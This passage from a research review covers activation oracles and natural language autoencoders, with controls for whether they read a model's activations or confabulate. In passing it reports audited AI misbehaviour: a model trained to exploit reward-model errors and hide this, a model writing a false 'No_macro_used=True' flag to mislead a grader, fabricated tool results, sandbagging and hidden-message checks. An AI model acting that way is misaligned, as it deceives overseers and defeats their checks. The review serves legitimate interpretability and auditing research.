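The LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time on the original version and 3% of the time after shuffling. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on sports and board games, which Li and colleagues attribute to lucky guesses, since there are few common sports and Patchscopes gets many attempts. When they scored the answers from the shuffled version against the original attributes, accuracy went up. The decoders were reporting what a person with that name would probably like rather than what the target model had learned about that person.

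A decoder could score zero on Fantasy even if it could tell that the activation encoded something unusual, because it has to spell out a word it has never seen. The shuffled version is the fairer test because its answers are ordinary words that any language model can write.

Li and colleagues then taught the decoder the Fantasy facts too, using a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible values for each attribute. Accuracy rose to between 0.15 and 0.33 for the LatentQA decoder, and between 0.18 and 0.47 for Patchscopes. To check whether the decoder had only lacked the vocabulary to read the target model, they also ran the opposite test. This time the decoder knew the facts, but the target model had never learned them. A decoder that reported only the target model's knowledge should have scored zero, but the LatentQA decoder scored between 0.12 and 0.45, and Patchscopes between 0.24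 and 0.50.

Averaged over the attributes, the LatentQA decoder scored 0.24 when the target model had learned the facts and 0.27 when it had not, and Patchscopes scored 0.35 and 0.37 respectively. This difference in the target model had no visible effect on the scores. Guessing among so few possible values would account for part of these scores, but a decoder can guess from a list of invented words only if it has learned the list.

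These experiments used models of about eight billion parameters and only two kinds of decoder. The trained decoder had learned only from questions about instructions, a narrower range of training data than activation oracles get.

### Where activation oracles fail

Broader training has not removed the problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports tests of the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and prompts for specifics produced confident but made-up details. Many apparent successes could have come from text inversion, which is unsurprising because most of an oracle's training is predicting the tokens near an activation.

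Three of the tasks ruled text inversion out, and the oracles were at or near chance on all of them:

- The target model received an arithmetic problem, and the oracle had to predict the answer before the model wrote any of it. It produced the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
- The target model changed its answer to suit the user's preference, then wrote a justification that did not mention the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning that no preference had influenced.
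- The target model received a logic puzzle with a vital piece of information missing, and the oracle could not identify what the model was confused about.

The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. However, when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the decoded point.

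Another case study covered subjects that Chinese models censor. An oracle for Qwen starts as a copy of Qwen, so it was trained on the same data about those subjects. If it outputs a fact that the target model withholds, the fact may come from the activation or from the oracle's own training. The study found that such facts came mostly from the oracle's training.

The oracles did show some ability on tasks closer to their training. They detected subtle steering before it affected the target model's text, chose between plausible reasons for a change of direction, and predicted neighbouring tokens. The study presents its results as a setback for the released oracles rather than for the whole approach, and describes the limitations as fixable.

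Different decoders can also give quite different accounts of the same activation. Denamganaï gave the same activations to a released oracle, with one general request, and to a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The two outputs shared only a minority of their concepts. Readers were somewhat worse at picking out the true account of the activation from the oracle's answer than from the NLA's description. What a reader learns therefore depends heavily on which decoder wrote the text. The disagreement does not prove that either decoder invented anything, since the two may have described different parts of a rich activation.

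### Answers suggested by the question

Unlike an NLA, an oracle answers a particular question, and the question can contain a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their NLA decoders into oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the score by about 10% in either direction. For a model that was deliberately underperforming, one question was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and another was "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which suggests an explanation.

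They also found the oracles' inventions harder to make sense of than those in NLA descriptions. When asked about a request concerning electronic locks, one oracle produced a theory about memorable brand names. They think the question gives an oracle material for a plausible story, so they put more weight on unprompted mentions. For example, NLA descriptions referred to Russian in the transcript where Claude later switched languages, although nobody had asked whether the model thought the user was Russian.

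A hint can produce false positives, and a badly chosen question can make an oracle miss information that is in the activations. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to find out whether a model had settled on an answer before it began to reason. As a check, the researchers gave an oracle activations from a passage in which the model had already stated its answer. They had decided beforehand that a working oracle should get about 10 of 16 right. The question "What answer is this model going to give?" produced 2 correct answers, while "What is the model recommending?" produced 7 from the same activations.

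Only a question that listed the possible answers recovered the expected result. The researchers suspect that such questions are closer to the oracle's training data. They conclude that a negative result is weak evidence unless the same wording has recovered the answer from an activation known to contain it.

This is a problem for auditors, because the questions that work best also supply the most hints. One partial solution is to ask each question twice, with the answer options in opposite orders. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this when asking the oracle whether the target model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers measure how strongly the oracle favors one word over the other in each order, then average the results. Averaging cancels a bias toward whichever option comes last, but it would not cancel a general bias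 toward the word "evaluation", which only a comparison with activations from ordinary use could reveal.

Measuring the strength of the preference can also detect learning that a count of correct answers would miss. An oracle that answers "no" to every question about flattery scores 50% on a balanced test, the same as guessing, but it may still give "yes" a higher probability when the model is flattering the user than when it isn't.

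### Attempts to repair oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training in four ways. They used text written by the target model, improved the conversational examples, supplied activations from more layers and adjusted how the oracle receives them. They describe the gain in capability as marginal but the practical improvements as substantial, since the aim was to reduce vagueness and invention. They also published tests for comparing oracles.

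Another approach is to accept that oracles will make mistakes and try to identify which answers can be trusted. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence when it tries to identify a secret word fine-tuned into a model. If the auditor can list the possible words, the best method is to score each one directly. Otherwise, the auditor can ask the question 20 times and measure how often the answers agree. Rescaling the probability of a single answer works as well and takes much less computation, but requires some labelled examples to set the scale.

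Agreement among an oracle's answers does not show where they came from. An oracle would often give consistent answers if it used the same few numbers for every arithmetic problem, or if it answered from its own knowledge. Confidence estimates are therefore most useful on tasks where other controls have already shown that the oracle depends on the activation.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead separate reading from answering. An inverter first recovers as much of the source text as it can, without seeing any question. A different model then answers the question from this text alone. If the answer is wrong, an auditor can check the recovered text to see whether the information was already missing or the second model mishandled it.

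The inverter first learns to reproduce source texts. It then writes eight versions of each text and is trained further to favor those that preserve the general meaning, specific details, names and numbers. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the complete system scored 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the best decoder that answered questions directly. A smaller inverter built on Qwen3 4B scored 0.62.

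The extra training raised the share of highly repetitive recovered texts from no more than 2% to 28% and 37% for these two inverters. The same model also answered the questions, graded the answers and provided the training rewards, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. The method still performs text inversion but makes it visible, which helps someone who wants to know what the source text was. Finding out what the target model concluded from the text will require a different tool.

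### Facts that are missing from the prompt

Several experiments show that decoders can read a target model's knowledge, because the answer was not in the source text, the question or the decoder's training.

Karvonen and colleagues' test on invented people, described earlier, was their own version of PersonaQA with shuffled attributes. Their oracles got only a minority of the answers right but did better than untrained models. The oracles started as copies of the original models from before those models had learned about the invented people, so the oracles' own knowledge would not have helped. Text inversion would have recovered only a name, since the source text contained nothing else.

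The low scores may partly reflect how the target models stored the facts. The models could answer most open questions but were close to chance when the researchers asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form. An activation at a person's name may contain only weak information about that person's favourite drink. Karvonen and colleagues note for comparison that Li and colleagues' linear probes reached only about 25% on similar data.

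Another of their experiments removed most of the source text from the vector. They fine-tuned models to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversation. They then asked a fine-tuned model and its original version for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle the difference. Because both models received the same request, the difference mostly reflected the fine-tuning. An automated investigator with access to the oracle's answers could typically identify the subject of the bad advice. It did about as well as an investigator using a specialized method that needs adjusting for each task, and slightly better than one that could only talk to the models.

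Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three versions of each of four open models to hint at a secret word without writing it, using "moon" for one version, "ship" for another and "snow" for the third. They gave all three versions the same prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the words, and decoded the activations from these prompts with the NLA for the original model. The descriptions named the version's own secret word between 12% and 25% of the time, and another version's secret word at most 2.8% of the time.

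The text, the instruction and the decoder were identical, so only the activations could have caused the difference. The decoder might still have extracted a related idea, such as tides or the night sky, and inferred "moon" from it. Even then, the related idea would have come from the activation.

Secret words are an easy target, however. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that a model picks up in ordinary training but can't readily report. They gave Qwen3 8B blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked it to identify the blogger's age, the book's period or the essayist's native language. They also asked it to answer without the text, from NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations. It did better with the descriptions under almost all of 32 wordings.

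This reverses the result of the text-only baseline. It suggests that Qwen represents such things because they help it predict text, even though it is poor at stating them when asked. But the NLA might also contribute, because its warm start trained it on another model's comments about style and genre. It may therefore recognize an eighteenth-century sentence better than Qwen does in conversation. Comparing descriptions of matched and mismatched activations would not show whether the NLA contributes, since the decoder would still need the right activation to recognize the style.

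The advantage may not extend to questions about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite 2026 work by Karvonen and others in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than a reader with only the transcript at predicting whether editing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about such alternatives.

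### Finding a planted objective

The most realistic positive result is the NLA audit of the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive was to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training. The model's designers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 such errors, for example a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this.

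To succeed, an investigator had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors, not just that it had an odd habit. In a typical success, the investigator asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, decoded the response and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The descriptions sometimes mentioned the Oxford study.

Earlier investigators succeeded only when they could search the target model's training data or use a sparse autoencoder trained on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their NLA and a new sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the fictional study. The resulting sparse autoencoder had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. Investigators with the NLA still occasionally found that idea, but they did not find significantly more of the individual habits. When investigators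 could search the documents from the first stage of training, they usually found the study within a few searches, and the NLA did not help further.

The NLA still had knowledge of the fictional study in its weights because it started, as usual, from copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point this out and suggest that training the NLA brought out knowledge the model already had.

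### Decoders that start as copies of the target model

The audit did not test whether the decoder got the motive from the activations or from its own knowledge of the study, so any explanation is an interpretation of the available evidence. There are roughly three possibilities. The activation may have encoded the idea of exploiting reward models, and the decoder reported it. The activation may have encoded only an inappropriate use of chocolate, and the decoder added the motive from its knowledge of the study. Or the decoder may have tended to write about reward models whatever activation it received.

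The difference between layers counts against the last two possibilities. Descriptions from the later layer named particular habits but not reward models. That layer's decoder probably also started as a copy of the model, in which case it knew about the study too. If it needed only a reminder, the habits it was describing should have led it to mention reward models. Earlier work with sparse autoencoders also found features for reward-model errors just before the middle of the model but not at later layers. The activation therefore probably encoded the idea, although the decoder's knowledge may have made it easier to put into words.

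Two further tests would give a firmer answer. A researcher could run this NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a chocolate recipe and see whether the descriptions still mention reward models. They could also train an NLA from the ordinary model and apply it to the one with the hidden motive. The secret-word experiment of Torrielli and colleagues resembles the second test. It succeeded, which shows that a decoder doesn't always need the target model's special knowledge.

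Whether an idea came from the embedding or the decoder matters more for some auditing purposes than for others. If the decoder is a copy of the model and its description mentions exploiting reward models, then the model's weights contain that idea, which an auditor would certainly want to know. But if the idea came from the decoder's weights, the description is no evidence that the idea was active in the model while it wrote the recipe.

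Using a copy also has a practical justification. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six sets of facts, whereas Llama scored between 0.41 and 0.84 when decoding its own. Some researchers interpret results like this as a sign that models have privileged access to their own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that a copy already represents information in the same way as the target model, while another model first has to learn a translation. Zhao and colleagues' success with a Qwen inverter for Llama's activations fits this explanation, since their system includes an adapter that learns the translation.

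A decoder can also be worse at finding a secret in a model's activations if it was trained on a model with the same secret. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf", and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. For the copies that gave helpful clues and had no other fine-tuning, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret.

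A linear probe could still detect the word inside the oracle, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers partly restored its ability to write the word. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to treat "leaf" as background, because every activation in training carried a trace of it while the correct answers were about something else. An auditor who trains a new oracle for a suspicious model might therefore teach it to overlook what is unusual about that model. The experiment covered only one base model and five words, but it is a reason to use an oracle for the original model as well.

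### Controls for a sound test

Each of the controls in these studies removes one possible source of a correct answer.

| Control | What the researcher does | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Gives a model the source text and the question, but no activation | The test does not require anything beyond the text and common knowledge |
| No activation | Asks the decoder the question and leaves out the activation | The question or the decoder's own knowledge is enough |
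| Shuffled baseline | Gives the decoder an activation from a different item | Many items share an answer, or the question suggests it |
| Mismatched knowledge, target model knows more | Asks about facts that only the target model has learned | The decoder obtained them from the activation |
| Mismatched knowledge, decoder knows more | Asks about facts that only the decoder has learned | The decoder is reporting its own knowledge |

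The shuffled baseline is the easiest to run and often the most revealing. Suppose 70 of 100 texts are in English and 30 are in French, and the decoder has to name the language. A decoder that always answers "English" scores 70% with either the right activations or shuffled ones. A decoder that identifies the language perfectly from the activations scores 100% with the right ones and about 58% with shuffled ones, since two randomly chosen texts will often be in the same language. This drop is evidence that the decoder depends on the activation. However, a decoder that relies on text inversion will show the same drop, because the recovered text also changes with the activation, so a test needs the text-only baseline too.

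Mismatched knowledge is the most demanding control because it usually requires fine-tuning a model. Li and colleagues suggest an easier alternative that uses questions the target model and the decoder already answer differently. If the decoder's answer changes to match the target model's when it receives the activation, the decoder is probably drawing on the target model's knowledge.

The result of a text-only baseline also depends on which model reads the text. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiment, Qwen3 8B was more accurate about bloggers, books and essayists when it read the descriptions than when it read the texts. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the texts, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either. The descriptions therefore revealed something that Qwen could not report about its own input, but an auditor with access to a stronger model would have done better to give that model the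 original texts.

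## Invented details and whether readers can reject them

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) often describe the subject of a text correctly but invent the details. For Claude Opus 4.6, nearly two-thirds of their claims about a text's themes were true, compared with about a quarter of their claims about specific details. Training for better reconstruction did not reduce these errors, and in smaller open models the errors increased. Readers can usually tell which conversation a description came from, but the description does little to help them reject a false account of that conversation that is wrong in only one or two details.

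### False claims about the right subject

A confabulation is a fluent claim in a description that the source text or the activation does not support. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the decoder wrote that a text about Korean historical records refers to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the royal annals of the Joseon dynasty, but the text never mentions them. The claim fits the subject so well that a reader with only the description would have no reason to doubt it.

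Researchers usually count confabulations by comparing descriptions with the source text. Some of the claims they count may be garbled reports of what the activation encodes, as the rabbit in the couplet may have been.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents to measure how often the decoder confabulates. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each description, judged whether the document supported them and sorted them by how specific they were. The categories included themes, such as the text being about Joseon records; named entities, such as a king called Jungjong; and details, such as an alleged quotation. Haiku was generally reliable but put some claims in the wrong category.

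Claims about themes were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details, according to figures quoted in a later study that used a false warm start. Most of the false claims still had some connection to the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect training to reduce confabulation, because deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat, which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning probably does not encourage confabulation directly. The quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

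These figures cover only claims about the source text. Nobody has a comparable rate for claims about what the model planned or believed, because there is no text to check them against.

### Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens

Repetition can help readers decide which claims to trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token's activation also appeared in the earlier descriptions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

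How much this helps depends on how much more often true claims recur than false ones. If true claims were twice as likely to recur, seeing a named entity again would raise the chance that it is correct from 28% to about 44%, so a repeated name would still be wrong more often than right. For a theme, the chance would rise from 64% to about 78%.

Repetition across neighbouring tokens is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the activations come from nearly the same text and the same decoder decodes them all. If it associates Korean records with the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* at one token, it may well do so at the next.

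A reader who accepts only repeated claims will also discard some true ones. Bazzani and Mossing decoded models fine-tuned to keep a word secret, and the descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. But when a model had made up information, descriptions from anywhere in the made-up passage were about equally likely to mention the invention. Repetition is therefore a better test for content that the model represents over many tokens than for content that appears at only one.

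### Confabulation that increases with reconstruction

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated Anthropic's training on three open models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B) and got a less favourable result. They used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to split descriptions into claims and compare each with the source text. Their main measure, assertion risk, is the share of claims that the text contradicts or does not support. It excludes predictions about future text and claims about the model's hidden computation.

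Assertion risk rose by up to 11 percentage points during training, ending between 78% and 84%. It was also above 75% for all four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models.

In one case the source text was "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description for Qwen gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The decoder recovered that the sentence reveals someone's real name, and perhaps a few of the letters, but all three names were wrong.

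Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus between reconstruction and a "confabulation index". The index averages assertion risk and the number of writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences, each relative to its level after the warm start. Writing defects roughly doubled or more, while assertion risk rose by at most about 15% of its starting value, so worse writing accounts for most of the rise in the index. Any two quantities that increase steadily over a training run will also correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction necessarily brings more confabulation.

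### Useful descriptions with false claims

The same descriptions became more informative as they became less accurate. Lek and colleagues tested this with 658 pairs of similar texts, each with a question that the two texts answer differently. For "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", the question might be who lent the book. A language model answered it from the matching description and then from the description of the other text, without seeing either text. The score is

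ln(probability of the right answer with the matching description / probability with the mismatched one)

If the reader gives "Alice" a probability of 0.8 after the matching description and 0.2 after the other, the score is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If both descriptions say only that somebody lent a book, the probabilities are equal and the score is 0.

The average score rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 after the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred training steps. Most of this came from mismatched descriptions misleading the reader, which is partly a result of the formula. A reader who starts at a probability of 0.5 can gain at most ln 2, or 0.69, from a good description but can lose an unlimited amount from a misleading one. The gain from the matching description alone implies that the reader's typical probability for the right answer rose from 0.60–0.67 to 0.68–0.82. That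 is a real improvement, but it leaves a lot of room for error on a question with two possible answers.

Readers did much better when the alternatives were less similar. They picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description full of invented names can still convey the genre, subject and last few words, which is usually enough to recognize the right continuation.

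### Why the two findings differ

The two studies used different judges, but this is probably not the main reason their results differ. Lek and colleagues' judge found support for only 7.4% of claims from the released Qwen NLA. The study that changed the warm start used another judge on its own Qwen NLA, and that judge rated 7.6% of claims plausible. The NLAs and scoring rules differed, but the similar rates suggest that descriptions of Qwen's activations really are this unreliable.

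The target model is a more likely explanation. Assertion risk was 83% for the released Gemma 3 12B NLA and 76% for the 27B version, and Opus 4.6 is presumably much larger than either. Claude also wrote Anthropic's warm-start text, while a Qwen model wrote Lek and colleagues'. However, accuracy also fell during training in the Qwen experiments that used text by Claude, so a better writer does not seem to be enough to prevent the drop.

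The results may also be closer than they seem. An increase of a few points could look "roughly flat" when the judge makes mistakes. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of claims. At Anthropic's rates, a description with equal numbers of themes and details would be 44% true, while one with three themes for every seven details would be 36% true. Overall accuracy could therefore fall because descriptions became more specific, even if the decoder was no worse at either kind of claim.

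### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues propose a different reconstruction score. The reconstructor in an ordinary NLA outputs one vector, ideally the average direction of all the activations that fit the description. A description that rules out some activations without changing this average does not improve the score. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the decoder correctly describes it as horizontal. This eliminates half the possibilities, but the average is still (0, 0), so any prediction of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the description.

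Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor use the description to remove noise from a noisy copy of the activation. If the activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), the copy is almost as close to (0, 1) as to the correct vector. With noise of standard deviation 0.6 in each direction, an ideal reconstructor would give (1, 0) a probability of about 51% without the description. Knowing from the description that the activation is horizontal raises this to more than 95%. The decoder's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes noise at many different levels, so the decoder can be rewarded for information that ordinary reconstruction ignores.

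Flow-NLA kept nearly all the gains in usefulness, while assertion risk stayed near or below its warm-start level. These are the final assertion risks.

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | None released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Even the best of these NLAs made more unsupported claims than supported ones. Flow-NLA still rewards any wording that helps predict the activation, whether or not it is true. Lek and colleagues also caution that other differences between the runs may explain part of the improvement.

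A more direct approach is to reward true claims. After training an NLA for Qwen3 8B in roughly the usual way, Bazzani and Mossing trained it for 50 more steps with an added score from Claude Opus 4.8, which compared each description with the source text and four sampled continuations of it. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. The only clear downside was that the decoder became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected by steering.

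Penalizing false claims throughout training worked less well, because the decoder learned to be vague. One source text announced an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary decoder placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The decoder trained with the penalty wrote "likely university setting", which is more accurate mostly because it is less specific.

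Fact-checking methods can also discourage correct inferences. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, a forum post on experiments with Qwen 3.6 27B, reports that most named entities in the descriptions were false and that a fact-checking reward made the descriptions more truthful. But the check accepts only exact string matches, so a decoder that correctly wrote "Texas" for a text mentioning only Dallas would presumably get no credit.

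Neither kind of fact-checking tests claims about the model's reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing's scoring neither rewards nor penalizes claims about its inner state. Training could therefore make descriptions look more reliable without improving the claims that matter most to an auditor, because readers would see fewer of the mistakes about the text that remind them to doubt the rest.

### Picking the true account from a line-up

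Denamganaï directly tests whether a description helps someone reject a false account. For each of about 95 conversations between users and a chatbot, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, the user's actions and the assistant's actions. It then made up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, it changed the "reality-shifting" adventure a user was creating to a "time-traveling" one. Denamganaï kept a false version only if it read naturally, its new words did not occur in the conversation, and a judge who could see the conversation preferred the true account regardless of the order in which the two appeared.

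The reader receives the line-up and an NLA's description of one activation from near the end of the conversation. The score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. A reader may beat 0.5 without any evidence, though, because an unedited sentence can sound more natural than an edited one. Denamganaï therefore runs each line-up again with the description of a different conversation, which gives a shuffled baseline, and reports

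gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A language-model judge given descriptions of Qwen2.5 7B's activations scored 0.615, against a baseline of 0.563. This gain of 0.052 is about 12% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score of 1.

This score is easier to picture as a rate of correct choices. The judge names one account, and if it is wrong, the true account counts as tied with the rivals the judge did not name. With eight rivals, a wrong choice scores 3.5/8, or about 0.44. If every line-up had eight rivals, the judge would have chosen correctly about 32% of the time with the right description and 22% with the wrong one. Random guessing would be correct 11% of the time.

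An easier version replaces the rivals with true accounts of other conversations, so the reader only has to identify the right conversation. For Qwen, readers using the description, or the activation through the NLA's reconstructor, gained between 58% and 74%, but one small model trained to judge whether one text entails another could not identify the conversation from the description.

These are the gains against close rivals, first with the true account as written and then with it paraphrased. The paraphrase tests whether a reader relies on the wording rather than the claims.

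| Reader | Evidence | Original account | Paraphrased account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | The conversation | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language-model judge | NLA description, Qwen2.5 7B | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Language-model judge | NLA description, Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 25% |
| Small entailment model | The conversation | 62.9% | Not tested |
| Small entailment model | NLA description, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% (not significant) | 2.6% (not significant) |
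| The NLA's own reconstructor | NLA description, Qwen2.5 7B | 17.8% | 2.0% (not significant) |

Carelessness does not explain the judge's failure with descriptions, because its score on rivals with one changed claim rose to 0.976 when Denamganaï added a nonsense word to both the description and the true account. The reconstructor's gain nearly disappeared with the paraphrase, so the reconstructor had mostly been matching the account's wording.

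The near-perfect result with the conversation is partly due to the setup, since Denamganaï had already removed rivals that a judge would accept after reading the conversation. But the small entailment model recovered far more from the conversation than any reader did from a description, so the distinguishing facts must have been fairly plain in the text.

It is less clear where those facts were lost. A single activation near the end of a long conversation may not encode whether an adventure involved shifting reality or travelling in time, in which case even a faithful decoder could not report it. A linear probe on the activation gained only 17%, or 5% with the paraphrase, but a general-purpose probe can miss information too. Lek and colleagues' readers seem to have done better at telling similar texts apart, perhaps because many of their texts were short, like the sentence about Jonn Hart,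 so one activation had less to encode.

The line-ups also use rivals written by a language model, so they do not test whether a reader would notice details that the decoder itself invented. They show that a description can identify the right conversation and still be a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a particular claim about it.

### Reading descriptions for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read NLA descriptions for themes instead of relying on individual claims. Their accuracy figures support this advice, and the line-up test adds some support. In the Qwen line-ups, most readers who weren't shown the conversation gained significantly only on accounts of the kind of exchange or the assistant's actions.

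Themes may have an advantage partly because they are easier to get right. "The text is about history" is true of many documents, so a decoder could often be correct without using the activation. The 64% figure would be easier to interpret if compared with the rate for descriptions paired with the wrong texts.

The more serious objection is that readers often cannot check themes about a model's reasoning. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and then wrote "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The decoded descriptions mentioned a grader and described the flag as a way to mislead it. Readers can confirm from the script that the flag was false, but not why the model wrote it. An auditor who finds that themes like "Korean history" are accurate still learns little about whether themes like "misleading the grader" are.

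Denamganaï cites a benchmark by Blank and colleagues in which NLAs often recovered an intermediate idea the target model needed, such as "iron" to find the symbol for element 26. Yet nearly every description also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. Blank and colleagues conclude that claims nobody can verify deserve little confidence. Denamganaï points out that a description with false claims can still help a reader if its true claims are the ones that distinguish the right account. This is hard to rely on without knowing which claims are true.

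Auditors can partly check a theme by counting how often it appears where it should not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for five transcripts in which Opus 4.6 switched from English to another language, a different one each time. Descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the decoder was not just prone to writing about languages. The researchers also checked descriptions of 50 ordinary coding transcripts for awareness of being tested and found it in two, both conversations about designing tests.

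Bazzani and Mossing applied a similar check to dishonesty. They gave Qwen3 8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Some of the decoded descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". Their method raised a false alarm on only about 1% of transcripts without a made-up result. This is good evidence that the theme of fabrication depends on the situation, but weaker evidence that the model knew it was being untruthful, because the decoder might have recognized that the records looked artificial.

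In a description, who does what to whom can matter as much as the theme. "The model is deceiving the user" and "the model suspects that the user is deceiving it" are both about deception, but they call for opposite responses from an auditor. Readers of descriptions often get this kind of distinction wrong.

Descriptions can also omit themes they should include. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of activations right next to those words did not mention the suspicion.

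## Changing the description and rebuilding the vector

Researchers can test which parts of a description a reconstructor uses by editing the text and rebuilding the vector. Rewording usually moves the rebuilt vector only a little, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the text means. However, it relies on few of the details. In an audit of one released NLA, changing a specific claim made a measurable difference for only about 2% of the claims tested. If changing a claim does move the vector, the reconstructor must be using that claim, but the claim may still be false.

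### What an edit can show

Suppose a decoder describes an activation from a text about Dallas as "The state is Texas". If the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of that sentence, it should predict nearly the same vector from "This concerns the state of Texas" and a different one from "The state is Ohio". If the reworded sentence changes the vector a lot, some of the information was in the wording, and a person reading the description would miss it. If changing "Texas" to "Ohio" has no effect, the reconstructor was not using the name of the state, and training would not have penalized the decoder for naming the wrong one.

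These tests cover only the step from description to vector, so they don't involve the target model and can't show how the decoder produced the description. Researchers can also use an edited description to steer the target model, but that is a separate experiment.

### Rewording, reordering and translating

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes in their NLAs' descriptions by changing the text and measuring FVE again. Shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Translation should have broken any code that depended on exact English words. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text.

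Two other edits lowered FVE substantially, possibly more so late in training. One rewrote the description to make it coherent, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count these drops as clear evidence of a code, because both edits remove content. For example, the description that gave Di'Jonn Grizzell's real name as Ellis, then Gellell, then Ellzell contradicts itself, but the three wrong names together may give more information about the spelling than any one of them, and a coherent rewrite would keep only one. But contradictions and repetition could also carry a code, so the drops fit both explanations. Removing the same amount of text at random would give a useful comparison.

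Dingeto tried a different set of edits on the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. The scores below run from 0 (the rebuilt vector is no closer to the right activation than to an unrelated one) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Edit to the description | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
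| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

If the text hid a code in its surface form, we should see the opposite pattern, and paraphrasing should do great damage. The large drop from shuffling the words is not good evidence of a code, because word order affects meaning in English. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words but mean different things.

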